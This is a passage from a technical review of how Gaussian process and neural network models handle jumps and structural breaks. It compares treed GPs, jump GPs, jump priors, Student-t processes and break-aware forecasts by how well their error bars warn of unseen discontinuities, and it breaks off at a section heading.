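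Analysts who cannot sample everywhere often measure next at the input with the widest error bar. Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026), in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, drew 10,000 random sets of 15 training points in a square and found that the places where the GP's error bar was widest were concentrated in the corners. A point in the middle of the square has training points on all sides, but a point in a corner has them on only two, so the data narrow its error bar less. Two subtler rules, which choose the measurement expected to improve predictions across the whole square, mostly selected points in bands slightly inside the edges.

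These patterns arose without any function to measure. Bånkestad and colleagues note that, with fixed hyperparameters, none of the three rules can by itself identify the regions where the function varies most. Refitting the hyperparameters after each measurement can weaken or strengthen the bias. An analyst who always measures where the error bar is widest will therefore find a jump that lies in a corner, but may take a long time to reach one between two training points near the middle.

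## Do models built for jumps warn of jumps they have not seen?

Statisticians have developed several GP models for functions with jumps, and most of them fit a jump that the training data show far better than a standard GP does. They all locate the jump from training points on both sides of it. Away from those points, their error bars can be even narrower than a standard GP's.

### Splitting the input space

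Robert Gramacy and Herbert Lee's treed GP, from 2008, divides the inputs into boxes. It splits the training points in two at a threshold on one input, such as a weight of 2 kg, and can split either part again on the same input or another. Each final box, called a leaf, has its own stationary GP, fitted only to the points in that leaf. A random search draws many trees, favouring those that explain the data well, and the prediction averages over them.

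For the post office, one split at 2 kg gives two flat pieces. But every split runs parallel to an axis, so the tree can only approximate a slanted or curved boundary with a staircase. If a function jumps along the diagonal of a square, a tree with 20 leaves puts about 2.5% of the square on the wrong side. More leaves would reduce this error, but each would contain fewer training points. Mohammadi and colleagues object that the treed GP needs many simulation runs, which is impractical when the simulation is slow.

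### Choosing neighbours on the same side

The jump GP avoids dividing up the whole input space. Park (2022), in *Jump Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions*, makes a separate prediction for each new input:

1. Take the nearest training points, usually 25.
2. Draw a straight or quadratic boundary through this neighbourhood, and keep only the points on the same side as the new input.
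3. Fit a GP to these points. If a neighbour's output is more than about 2.5 noise standard deviations from the fit, it probably belongs on the other side.
4. Redraw the boundary and refit until the selection stops changing, then predict from the selected points alone.

Far from any jump, the boundary moves outside the neighbourhood and the method becomes an ordinary local GP. *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions* (Park, 2021) describes an earlier version, which fitted one GP to all the neighbours and another to only those on one side of the boundary, then kept the one with the higher marginal likelihood.

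Park tested the method on five simulated surfaces on the unit square. With a quadratic boundary, it assigned more than 95% of neighbours to the correct side in most settings. It was much more accurate than an ordinary local GP within 0.05 of a jump, and about as accurate further away. Park also compared mean squared errors on three real data sets.

| Data set | Examples | Jump GP, straight boundary | Local GP | Treed GP |
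|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion sensor readings | 10,153 | 0.623 | 0.972 | 1.157 |
| Microscope image of nanoparticles | 17,519 | 0.150 | 0.195 | 0.224 |
| Carbon nanotube yields | 52 | 0.894 | 1.540 | 1.013 |

On the two larger data sets, the treed GP did worse than a local GP that does not allow for jumps. It cut the microscope image into four strips along one axis, although the particles have curved edges.

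Park also scored the error bars, and the jump GP did better than the local GP near the jumps. The score is the average of −log φ(e/s), where e is the error, s is the posterior standard deviation and φ is the standard normal density. It penalises errors that are large relative to the error bar but omits the usual penalty for wide error bars, so the result does not show that the jump GP's error bars had the right width.

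The jump GP uses the outputs to select neighbours, so the outputs also affect its error bar. In the six-point example, with a step from −1 to 1, the standard GP's 95% interval at x = 0 ran from −0.16 to 0.16. If the jump GP selects the three points on the right and keeps an amplitude and length scale of 1, its interval runs from 0.27 to 1.73, which contains the upper level but not the lower one. The variance formula treats the selection as correct, so it leaves out the possibility that x = 0 belongs to the left side of the jump.

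### Discounting neighbours that do not fit

*Mind the Jumps* (Adjetey and She, 2025) treats neighbours from across a jump as outliers. Its robust local GP can adjust the outputs of only a limited number of neighbours, at most 15% of them in most of the experiments. Each adjustment can be as large as necessary, so it can cancel the influence of an output from the wrong side of the jump.

The method needs no boundary, which makes it practical with many inputs. Adjetey and She report that each prediction takes about half a second to compute, even with hundreds of inputs, and that the method is highly accurate on real data with sharp jumps.

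A limit of 15% can be too low near a jump. If 10 of 25 neighbours come from the other side, the method can adjust only three of them. Adjetey and She also offer a rule that sets the limit by counting the outputs far from the neighbourhood's median. But if most neighbours come from the other side, as can happen in a narrow region, the median also falls on that side, and the method discounts the points it should keep.

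The adjustments also appear only in the formula for the mean. The variance formula still counts every neighbour, including those whose outputs the method has cancelled, so the error bar does not widen to reflect the lost information, whereas Park's error bar does.

### Sorting the outputs into levels

Flowers and colleagues propose the modular jump GP, which uses standard software for each step. It first sorts the training outputs into two clusters, ignoring the inputs. A classifier then learns the probability that an input belongs to the upper cluster, and a GP receives this probability as an additional input. Two points on opposite sides of a jump may be close together in the original inputs, but one has a probability near 0 and the other near 1, so the kernel treats them as far apart.

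Near the jump, the probability is around one half. Few training points have a probability close to that, so a new input there is far from the data along the added dimension, and its error bar widens. On the raised sine wave, combining the added input with local fitting gave an almost perfect curve, with wider error bars only near the two jumps.

Flowers and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary GP, two local GPs and Park's jump GP. In each run they trained on a random 90% of the data and tested on the rest. They left the ordinary GP out of the largest test because it required too much computation.

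| Test | Examples | Inputs | Runs in which the modular jump GP had the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom (curved regions) | 10,201 | 2 | 96 of 100 |
| Star (narrow points) | 10,201 | 2 | 76 of 100 |
| Modified Michalewicz function | 100,000 | 4 | 27 of 30 |
| Factory transport simulation | 9,503 | 4 | 95 of 100 |

The factory simulation resembles the ring road in that transport times are usually short but rise suddenly when the vehicles work near capacity. The modular jump GP performed best in 95 of 100 runs of this simulation, but only by a small margin.

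These comparisons measure prediction error, not the quality of the intervals. On one split of the Phantom data, the root mean squared error was 0.154 for the ordinary GP and 0.121 for the modular jump GP. The two levels are about 0.6 apart, so a model would have an error of 0.121 if it predicted perfectly at 96% of the test points and chose the wrong level at the other 4%. Its intervals could cover 96% of the test points without ever widening near the jump.

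### Kernels with a jump built in

Mohammadi and colleagues keep a single GP for the whole input space but replace the stationary kernel. They try three approaches.

The neural network kernel comes from a network with one layer of infinitely many units and random weights. Each unit contributes a smoothed step, erf(u₀ + u₁x), centered at x = −u₀/u₁, where u₀ and u₁ are random with standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁. With σ₀ = 1 and σ₁ = 1,000, half of the steps lie within 0.001 of x = 0, so functions from this prior change abruptly there and are nearly flat elsewhere.

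The Gibbs kernel lets the length scale ℓ(x) vary with the input. For one input, its correlation is

√(2ℓℓ′/(ℓ² + ℓ′²)) exp(−(x − x′)²/(ℓ² + ℓ′²)),

where ℓ and ℓ′ are the length scales at x and x′. The square root equals 1 if the length scales are the same and 0.1 if one is 200 times the other. If ℓ(x) changes abruptly at some input, the values on either side can therefore be almost unrelated.

Input warping passes x through a function M before a standard kernel compares the inputs. An S-shaped M pushes apart points on opposite sides of its steep part and pulls together points on the same side.

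Mohammadi and colleagues tested the three approaches on a step from −1 to 1 at x₁ = 0, with two and five inputs. They used 20 training sets for each, with ten points per input, and measured only the prediction error. The squared exponential and Matérn kernels did worst. The neural network kernel was among the best, as were the Gibbs kernel and warping when they used an arctangent curve.

The test favoured these models, however, because the curves for the Gibbs kernel and for warping are steepest at 0, where the function jumped, and the analyst also specified which input had the jump. The neural network kernel also favours changes at 0. When Mohammadi and colleagues moved the step to 0.5, this kernel fitted poorly until they added a shift parameter. Maximum likelihood then put the step at 0.457. A kernel this sharp fits the wrong level between 0.457 and 0.5, and its error bars are computed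 as if the estimated location were known.

A small example with two noise-free training points shows how these kernels affect the error bars. The output is −1 at x = −0.5 and 1 at x = 0.5. The table gives the posterior standard deviation for three GPs with amplitude 1. The first two use a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, and the second also warps the input with M(x) = tanh(10x). The third uses the neural network kernel with σ₀ = 1 and σ₁ = 1,000.

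| Input x | Standard GP | Warped GP | Neural network kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |

At x = 0, all three models have a posterior mean of 0. The standard GP's 95% interval contains neither level, while the other two contain both, as an analyst would want at a jump in a known place.

At x = 0.2, the two models built for jumps have narrow intervals around the upper level. If the function jumped at 0.3 instead, those intervals would miss the true value.

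The last row is the most worrying because, at x = 100, the standard GP has returned to its prior but the other two models still predict a value near 1 with almost no uncertainty. The S-shaped curve has levelled off, so it maps 100 to nearly the same value as 0.5. With M(x) = arctan(10x), which levels off more slowly, the standard deviation is 0.19, still far below the standard GP's. These models handle one jump well by assuming that the function is nearly constant everywhere else.

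### A network that predicts quantiles

Polson and Sokolov replace the GP with a neural network. The network takes an input x and a level between 0 and 1, and returns the quantile of the output at that level. For the 95% quantile, the training penalty is 19 times as heavy for an output above the prediction as for one equally far below. A 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The network has no kernel tying neighbouring outputs together. In an example with one jump, the interval widened at the jump and stayed narrow elsewhere.

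They compared the network with a Matérn GP on surfaces with two regimes. Each surface consisted of two random smooth functions, with means of 0 and 13, that met along a slanted boundary. The difference between the means was 6.5 times the noise standard deviation of 2. They generated 20 surfaces for each number of inputs, with 1,600 training points and 400 test points on each.

Besides the root mean squared error (RMSE), they report the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average distance between random draws from the forecast and the actual output, minus half the average distance between two draws. Inaccurate forecasts and unnecessarily wide ones both raise the score, so lower is better.

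| Inputs | RMSE, GP | RMSE, network | CRPS, GP | CRPS, network | Coverage of the network's 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.514 | 2.168 | 1.379 | 1.224 | 89.4% |
| 3 | 2.762 | 2.197 | 1.515 | 1.236 | 88.5% |
| 4 | 3.122 | 2.245 | 1.716 | 1.267 | 84.5% |

Because of the noise, even a perfect forecaster would have an RMSE of 2 and a CRPS of 1.13. With four inputs, the network's CRPS was 0.14 above this minimum and the GP's was 0.59 above. The network's forecasts were much better overall, although its intervals became too short as the number of inputs grew. Polson and Sokolov do not report the coverage of the GP's intervals in this test.

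The network's 90% intervals were also too short on a small data set of 133 measurements of head acceleration in simulated motorcycle crashes. They covered 80% of test outputs, or 83% with five networks combined. The intervals from a GP that lets the noise level vary covered 87.5%.

On the Phantom and Star surfaces, Polson and Sokolov gave the network the same kind of added input as the modular jump GP. The network then matched or beat the modular jump GP, with a CRPS up to 46% lower. The result depended heavily on the classifier. On Phantom, replacing a 99.98% accurate classifier with an 82% accurate one raised the CRPS from 0.009 to 0.024.

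### A third price at the post office

Suppose the post office charges £4 up to 2 kg, £6 from 2 to 5 kg and £6.50 above that, but the records stop at 4 kg. Half of the recorded parcels cost £4 and half cost £6. The records show the jump at 2 kg but not the one at 5 kg.

If a standard GP's prior mean and amplitude are set to the mean (£5) and standard deviation (£1) of the recorded prices, its 95% band far beyond 4 kg runs from £3 to £7. The band contains £6.50 only because the visible jump has increased the amplitude.

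In a treed GP, the last leaf starts at 2 kg and has no upper limit. Every recorded price in it is £6, so a fitted amplitude would fall to zero, as it did with two equal outputs. The treed GP avoids this by averaging over its settings, but the leaf still contains no evidence that prices vary.

The jump GP predicts the cost of a 10 kg parcel from the 25 heaviest parcels on record. These also cost £6 each, so the fitted amplitude again shrinks towards zero. The robust local GP uses the same 25 parcels and finds no outliers among them.

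In a modular jump GP, the clusters are £4 and £6, and the classifier can only choose between them. Flowers and colleagues suggest adding more inputs for functions with more levels, but those levels must also appear in the training outputs. The effect on the error bar depends on the classifier. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, keeps the same probability for parcels heavier than any in the training data. A GP classifier's probability usually drifts back towards one half, which takes the new parcel further from the training data and widens the error bar, but the error bar would widen just as much if the price stayed at £6.

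If the records contained only parcels under 2 kg, the clustering would fail. The method assumes two price levels, so small random variations could lead it to split one level into two clusters that have nothing to do with a jump.

The quantile network learns its intervals only from outputs at the training inputs, and the quantile penalty does not make them widen with distance from those inputs. Polson and Sokolov met a related problem when they used the network to choose new measurements, because the spread of its quantiles could collapse as the network overfitted the growing data set. They replaced the spread with the disagreement among three networks. Each network has a fixed random component that training can cancel only where there are data, so the disagreement grows away from the data.

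None of these models escapes the two-worlds argument, because they too compute their error bars from the training data alone.

### When the position of the boundary is uncertain

These models can still give a useful warning in a gap in the data if the outputs on either side differ. Suppose the householder's heat pump uses 20 kWh a day at 3 °C and 50 kWh at −15 °C, with no readings in between. A model that allows for a jump can attribute the difference to a jump at an unknown temperature. For simplicity, assume electricity use is otherwise constant and the jump is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap.

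At −8 °C, the backup heater then has a 7/18 (39%) probability of being off and a 61% probability of being on, so a 95% interval has to include both 20 and 50 kWh. The same is true throughout the gap, except within about half a degree of either end. The interval contains the true value wherever the switch is in the gap, whereas a standard GP may give a narrow interval around a value that the heat pump never uses.

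This works only if the model averages over the possible positions of the boundary. A single best estimate of the position, like the step at 0.457, gives narrow intervals on both sides. The jump GP's variance formula has the same weakness because it assumes that one selection of neighbours is correct.

The uncertainty also shows where to measure next. Each reading in the middle of the remaining gap halves the range that could contain the switch, so five readings narrow it from 18 °C to about 0.6 °C. According to Polson and Sokolov, Park and colleagues found in 2026 that a rule for choosing new measurements with jump GPs must account for bias near the boundaries as well as variance. Such a rule directs measurements towards boundaries already found, leaving fewer for regions where a jump has gone unnoticed.

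## Can a model be given a prior that expects breaks it has not seen?

A prior can allow for jumps as well as smooth variation. The analyst specifies how often jumps occur and how large they tend to be, and the predictions average over the jumps that may lie beyond the data. By the two-worlds argument, this raises the probability the model assigns to a hidden jump by the same amount whether or not there is one, so the reliability of the error bars depends on how accurate the assumed rate and sizes are.

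### A coal seam with faults

Suppose a coal seam is level except where faults cross it. Along a survey line, faults occur at random at a rate of 0.1 per kilometre, and each one moves the seam up or down by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 10 metres. One kilometre past the last borehole, the variance of the seam's depth is the expected number of faults times the mean squared shift, or 0.1 × 10² = 10 square metres, so the standard deviation is 3.2 metres.

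A GP has exactly the same covariance if its kernel is that of Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate stretches are independent. The GP's variance grows by 10 for every kilometre past the last borehole, so its error bar widens without limit. The table compares the two models' bands one kilometre past that borehole.

| Band | Jump process | GP with the same covariance |
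|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±0 m | ±5.2 m |
| 95% | ±6.4 m | ±6.2 m |
| 99% | ±16.6 m | ±8.1 m |
| 99.9% | ±26.6 m | ±10.4 m |

If the jump process is the true model, the GP's 95% band contains the seam about 95% of the time, so the band would pass a coverage check at that level. But most of this coverage comes from the 90% of cases in which no fault crosses the kilometre. When at least one fault does, the seam lies outside the band 54% of the time.

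The two models have the same variance, and they differ most on large moves. Over one kilometre, a move of more than five standard deviations (15.8 metres) has a probability of about 1.2% under the jump process and about 6 in 10 million under the GP, a ratio of about 20,000. The difference shrinks with distance, because the sum of many jumps is close to Gaussian. At 100 kilometres, where the jump process has ten faults on average, a move of more than five standard deviations for that distance is only about 20 times as likely under the jump process as under the GP.

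A plot of only the jump process's 90% band can also mislead. In the first row of the table, that band has no width because the seam continues unchanged with a probability of 90.5%, so the plot would give no sign that the model allows for faults. The probability of a move large enough to matter is more informative.

The prior must also describe the right kind of break. Suppose two boreholes a kilometre apart reach the seam at exactly the same depth. Under this jump process, the probability of a fault between them falls from 9.5% to zero, because the shifts of two or more faults would have to cancel exactly. The model would therefore rule out a sunken block between the boreholes. To allow for one, the analyst would need a prior in which the seam can return to its old level, for example one that draws each new level from a short list.

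### Fatter tails from a Student-t process

A simpler way to make large surprises less improbable is to replace the GP with a Student-t process, one of the remedies that Coker and Doshi-Velez tried on out-of-distribution data. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, derive it by treating the whole kernel as unknown and averaging over possible kernels. They also show that a GP gives the same process when only the overall scale of its kernel is unknown, so the training outputs in effect adjust only that scale.

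For a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean is the same as the GP's, and the posterior variance is

variance = (ν + β − 2)/(ν + n − 2) × (GP variance), where β = yᵀK⁻¹y.

Here n is the number of training outputs, and K includes the noise. The degrees of freedom, ν, must exceed 2, and smaller values give fatter tails. The quantity β measures how surprising the training outputs are under the kernel. Its expected value is n, so the error bars widen if the outputs are more surprising than expected and narrow if they are less so.

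In the six-point step example, β is 8.7. With ν = 5, the variance grows by a factor of 1.3, which widens the 95% interval at the centre of the jump from ±0.16 to ±0.18, although the function goes from −1 to 1 there. The factor is the same at every input, as a fitted amplitude is.

Calm outputs narrow the error bars, as they do when the analyst averages over the amplitude. In the two-point example, β is 0 and the factor is 3/5 whether or not there is a hidden plateau.

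The fat tails also fade as ordinary data accumulate. Before any data, a Student-t process with ν = 5 gives a move of more than five standard deviations a probability of 0.13%. *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes* (2018) notes that β is close to n when a GP generated the outputs, which makes the factor close to 1. After 50 such outputs, the probability of a move that large far from the data is about 4 in a million.

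Shah and colleagues compared the Student-t process with the GP on five data sets, and the Student-t process gave the test outputs a higher likelihood on all of them. One set contained two years of daily snowfall in Whistler, Canada, which changes abruptly with the seasons. The average log likelihood there was 25.7 for the Student-t process and 4.0 for the GP, although their squared errors were nearly equal. This is good evidence that the Student-t process's error bars suit data with irregular variation. But two years of records contain several changes of season, so the test provides little evidence about a change that the data do not show.

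### A forecast that allows for new breaks

Economists have gone further and used past breaks to estimate how future ones will behave. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) uses this approach to forecast the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. The details and figures below come from the 2004 working paper of the same title. The method has four steps.

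1. Divide the past into regimes. Within a regime, next month's rate equals a constant, plus a coefficient times this month's rate, plus noise. The constant, the coefficient and the noise variance change only when a new regime begins.
2. Treat each regime's parameters as a draw from a common distribution, and use all the past regimes to estimate its centre and spread.
3. Estimate the probability that a regime continues for another month, using the lengths of past regimes and of the current one.
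4. Simulate many futures. In each, the current regime may continue throughout or end in some month, in which case the new regime's parameters come from the common distribution. More breaks may follow.

The forecast weights these futures by their probabilities. A new break adds little uncertainty if the past regimes were similar, because the common distribution is then narrow, and much more if they were very different.

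The working paper fits the model to monthly rates from July 1947 to December 1997 and finds six breaks. The noise variance was about 2.5 in the regime from October 1979 to October 1982, but only 0.04 in the regime after July 1989. At the average values of the fitted settings, a new regime would have about a 2.8% chance of ending in any given month.

Pesaran and colleagues then forecast each of the next 60 months from December 1997 and compared these forecasts with ones that used only the latest regime and allowed no new breaks. An outcome is a miss if it falls below the 5th percentile of the forecast or above the 95th, so a well-calibrated forecast would miss about 10% of the time.

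| Measure | No new breaks | New breaks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error, percentage points | 1.58 | 1.37 |
| Misses, 1998 to 2002 | 35% | 18% |
| Misses, 2001 and 2002 only | 67% | 0% |

Interest rates fell sharply after 2000, and a separate fit to the later data suggested a break around that time. The model that allowed for new breaks had not predicted this fall, but its forecast was wide enough to include it.

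The gain was smaller than the last row suggests. The percentages imply that, in the first three years, the model with new breaks missed in 11 of 36 months and the other model in 5. A model fitted to the whole sample without any breaks had an error of 2.06 percentage points, so about 70% of the improvement from 2.06 to 1.37 came from recognising the breaks already in the data, and the rest from allowing for new ones. All 60 forecasts also start from the same month and follow a single series, so they amount to one trial of the method, and a different five years might have contained no break.

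### A test on sixty series

Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) tested this model much more broadly in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*. They compared it and several other break models with simpler methods on 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series from 1959 to 2011. They forecast roughly the last 60% of each series, refitting the models after every new observation.

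A break model had the smallest point-forecast error for 85% of the quarterly series one quarter ahead and for 67% of the monthly series one month ahead, mostly by margins below 5%. But a model without a break process gave the highest probability to the actual outcome for roughly 80% of the quarterly series and 95% of the monthly ones. On average, neither difference was statistically significant.

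Bauwens and colleagues attribute the reversal at least partly to the widths of the forecast distributions. An average over all periods rewards wide forecasts only when a break occurs and penalises them otherwise. Many of the winning methods refitted a simple model to a rolling window of only the last few years. Such a method has no prior on future breaks, but data from the old regime soon drop out of its window after a break. An analyst who can refit every quarter may therefore gain little from a break prior, whereas one who must commit to a five-year forecast cannot wait for new data.

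The paper also explains that the regimes need a common distribution because, if a new regime had nothing in common with earlier ones, the forecast after a break would come entirely from the analyst's prior. A deliberately vague prior could then produce absurd forecasts. One alternative is to centre each new regime on the one before it. The 2000s are then more likely to resemble the 1990s than the 1950s, whereas under the common distribution they are equally likely to resemble either. With only one or two past breaks, there is little evidence for choosing between these assumptions.

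### What if no break has ever occurred?

The Treasury bill model had six breaks to learn from, but the ice-cream kiosk's records may contain none. Suppose the kiosk's owner has recorded 50 months without a rival opening nearby, and that the probability of an opening is the same every month.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession starts from a uniform prior on this probability. After s events in n periods, it puts the probability of an event in the next period at (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the owner had already seen one month with an opening and one without. With no openings in 50 months, this is 1/52, or 1.9%.

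The 95% upper bound is about three times as high, at 5.8% per month, because at that probability there would be a 5% chance of seeing no opening in 50 months. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of periods, gives 6%. The record is also compatible with a probability of almost zero.

Over the next ten months, the probability of at least one opening is 16% under the uniform prior, 45% at the upper bound and 1% if the monthly probability is 0.1%. The choice of prior also has a large effect. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, is equivalent to having already seen half a month with an opening and half a month without. It puts the probability for the next month at 0.5/51, or about 1%, which is about half of what Laplace's rule gives.

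The quiet months contain no information about the size of a break. A rival might take 5% of the kiosk's sales or 80%. The owner can learn both the rate and the size of breaks from other kiosks. If 200 similar kiosks had met 60 new rivals in ten years, the rate would be 3% a year, and the 60 cases would show how far sales usually fell. This replaces a guess about one kiosk with an assumption that the kiosks are alike, which the owner can at least partly check.

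The rule also assumes that future periods resemble past ones. This is plausible for the kiosk but wrong for the ring road, where 50 months of light traffic give almost no evidence about the chance of a jam near capacity. Before using a record without breaks to estimate the rate, an analyst has to ask whether a break could have happened under the recorded conditions.

Even a long record with visible breaks may not establish how often breaks occur, because the count depends on the data and the method. Bauwens and colleagues found at most three breaks in any quarterly series, but ten of the monthly series had at least four each, and three series had breaks only when measured monthly. Boot and Pick (2019) developed a test for whether modelling a break improves a forecast. Small breaks often fail this test, because fitting separate parameters after the break adds more error than it removes. In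 many macroeconomic series, they found that breaks that matter for forecasting are much rarer than earlier tests had indicated. A rate taken from those earlier tests could therefore make the error bars too wide, unless the analyst also recorded how small most of the breaks were.

Even if the rate of jumps is uncertain, a small positive rate is better than zero, because the probability of a jump can then rise once outcomes from the new regime start to arrive. If the prior rules out jumps completely, no later evidence can raise that probability above zero.

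### Breaks in the scaling curves of neural networks

A scaling curve shows how a neural network's error changes as the network or its training data grow. Developers extrapolate such curves to decide whether a larger, more expensive training run is worthwhile. The error usually falls smoothly, but sometimes it starts to fall faster after a certain size. It can also rise for a while before falling again, a pattern called double descent.

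In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) put these breaks into a prior. They wrote a program that generates artificial curves. Some fall without a break, some fall with one to three breaks, and others fall, rise and fall again. They then trained a neural network on 1.6 million of these curves. The network received each curve up to some cut-off and learned to predict a distribution for the rest. The trained network approximates the Bayesian forecast under the prior, so the prior can be anything that a program can sample from.

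On 16 real curves with double descent, the average log likelihood of the unseen points was 2.57 for this network, 1.32 for the next best method and −3.29 for a GP with deep kernel learning. When Lee and colleagues retrained the network with a simpler prior that had no breaks, it scored 1.20 on these curves. Adding breaks to the prior raised the score to 2.12, and then adding rising stretches raised it to 2.57. On curves from language tasks, which are mostly simple, the same additions lowered the score from 2.92 to 2.77.

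But the prior for these forecasts deliberately leaves out some breaks. When an artificial curve rises in the middle, the cut-off never comes before the rise. When a curve falls with breaks, the cut-off always comes after the last break, so the network is never trained on a falling curve that breaks after the cut-off. Lee and colleagues explain that almost anything could happen after such a break, so allowing for it would lead to excessive uncertainty and poor predictions.

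If the visible part of a curve is already rising, the network predicts a change that the data do not show. It has learned from the artificial curves that a rise eventually ends, so its forecast turns downward at an uncertain point. This prediction comes from knowledge of how other scaling curves behave, just as the kiosk owner's would come from other kiosks. In one of the plotted examples, however, the visible part was still in its first fall. The network predicted that the curve would keep falling, but it turned upward. Placing some cut-offs before the breaks would make the forecasts allow for such turns, but would also widen the intervals for curves that keep falling.

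## Do Bayesian neural networks give better warning?

A neural network's predictions depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior probability for each setting and updates it according to how well that setting explains the data. Its error bar measures how much the prediction varies across the probable settings. Many settings can fit the same training data, so researchers widely assumed that their predictions would differ on unfamiliar inputs and that the wider error bars would serve as a warning.

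*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) challenges this assumption with a thought experiment. Suppose a model allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input, and g generates the data. Once the data have ruled out h, the model has no uncertainty left, even at inputs far from the training data.

For example, let g be 0 everywhere and h be 1 everywhere, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 1. If both functions start with equal probability, 20 measurements typically favour g by about 22,000 to 1. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.007, whether among the training inputs or a million units away. The model does not include a function that equals g among the training inputs and jumps beyond them, so the probability of such a function is always zero.

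A neural network can represent far more than two functions, so we need to know which of them its prior makes more probable. For very wide networks, GP theory lets us determine this exactly.

### A very wide network is a Gaussian process

A network with one hidden layer of H units computes

f(x) = b + v₁h(u₁·x + c₁) + … + v_H h(u_H·x + c_H),

where h is a fixed function called the activation. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose all the weights are independent and random, with mean zero. Let b have variance σ_b² and each v have variance σ_w²/H. The output at x is then a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as H grows. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, which makes f a GP. Its kernel is

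k(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(u·x + c) h(u·x′ + c)],

where E is the average over the random weights u and c of one unit.

Radford Neal proved this for one hidden layer in 1996, and two groups extended it to deeper networks in 2018. The neural network kernel that Mohammadi and colleagues used for functions with jumps is the case where h is a smoothed step.

The usual GP formulas therefore give the posterior of an infinitely wide network, without the approximations that Bayesian inference in ordinary networks requires. For regression with a fixed prior and noise level, the network's error bars do not depend on the training outputs. Replacing a GP with such a network changes only the kernel.

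### Error bars that do not follow the data

D'Angelo and Henning write the posterior variance at a new input x∗ as

k(x∗, x∗) − β₁k(x∗, x₁) − … − βₙk(x∗, xₙ),

where each β depends on the inputs alone. With the squared exponential kernel, the first term is the same everywhere, and the other terms matter only near training points. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs, which is what an analyst wants for flagging unfamiliar inputs. The comparison is loose. It treats the β's as never negative, for example, although they are the weights in the posterior mean, some of which were negative in the six-point example.

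The first term of the ReLU kernel grows with the size of the input, and the other terms depend on the sizes of two inputs and the angle between them, so the kernel does not measure distance. The next table shows the effect for two noise-free training points at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The ReLU network has one infinitely wide hidden layer with σ_b = σ_w = 1, and the squared exponential kernel has an amplitude and length scale of 1. The two priors have different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

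| New input | Distance to nearest training point | Standard deviation, squared exponential | Standard deviation, ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1.4 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| (0, 0) | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| (4, 4) | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| (2, −2) | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| (10, 10) | 11.3 | 1.00 | 3.30 |

The ReLU network's error bar is narrower at (0, 0), in the middle of the gap, than at (3, 1), even though (0, 0) is twice as far from the data. Anyone worried about a jump in the gap would want the opposite. Far outside the data, the ReLU network's error bar keeps widening while the squared exponential's levels off at a maximum, so the network's could cover a larger jump there.

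D'Angelo and Henning found the same pattern with 20 training points scattered around these two centres. They also placed 50 training points on two concentric rings. The squared exponential kernel gave high uncertainty in the empty centre and between the rings, but ReLU networks did not.

These infinitely wide networks fitted the training data well, so a good fit is no evidence that the error bars widen in the right places. The error bars also depend on the prior over the weights. In one example, the same network fitted the data well under two different priors, but the two priors gave very different error bars away from the data.

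Other activations can give a more suitable kernel. With a cosine activation, the kernel is a squared exponential apart from a constant and a term that is usually small. Bell-shaped units also give a kernel close to a squared exponential, but the network's uncertainty can shrink far from the origin, where an analyst would want it to be high.

### Do the results hold for small networks?

Real networks have a limited number of units, so D'Angelo and Henning repeated the tests on small ones. They drew weights from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but relatively accurate sampling method, and measured how much the sampled networks disagreed. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding GP. In a classification version, a ReLU network with five hidden units again showed little disagreement in regions without data. The problem therefore does not arise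 only from infinite width or crude approximations.

These tests used only one or two inputs, where distance is easy to interpret. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the squared exponential kernel no longer had a clear advantage. D'Angelo and Henning trained each model on 1,000 images of two digits, such as 0 and 1, and measured its uncertainty on images of the other digits and of clothing. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

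| Kernel | Accuracy on the two digits | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared exponential, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Squared exponential, length scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

Each image has 784 pixels, and the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images is a poor guide to whether they show the same kind of object. Some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images than some new images of familiar digits, so no length scale could separate the two groups. The advantage of the squared exponential kernel is therefore well supported only for problems with few input variables and a meaningful distance between points.

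D'Angelo and Henning also argue that accurate prediction can conflict with wide error bars on unfamiliar inputs. They fitted a sine wave twice, once with a squared exponential kernel and once with a periodic kernel. The test error was 0.029 with the squared exponential kernel and 0.014 with the periodic kernel, which also had the higher marginal likelihood. But the periodic kernel's error bars did not widen beyond the data, as is usual for such kernels. Choosing the kernel by test error or by marginal likelihood would therefore have selected the one that gives no warning there.

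### Confidence far from the data

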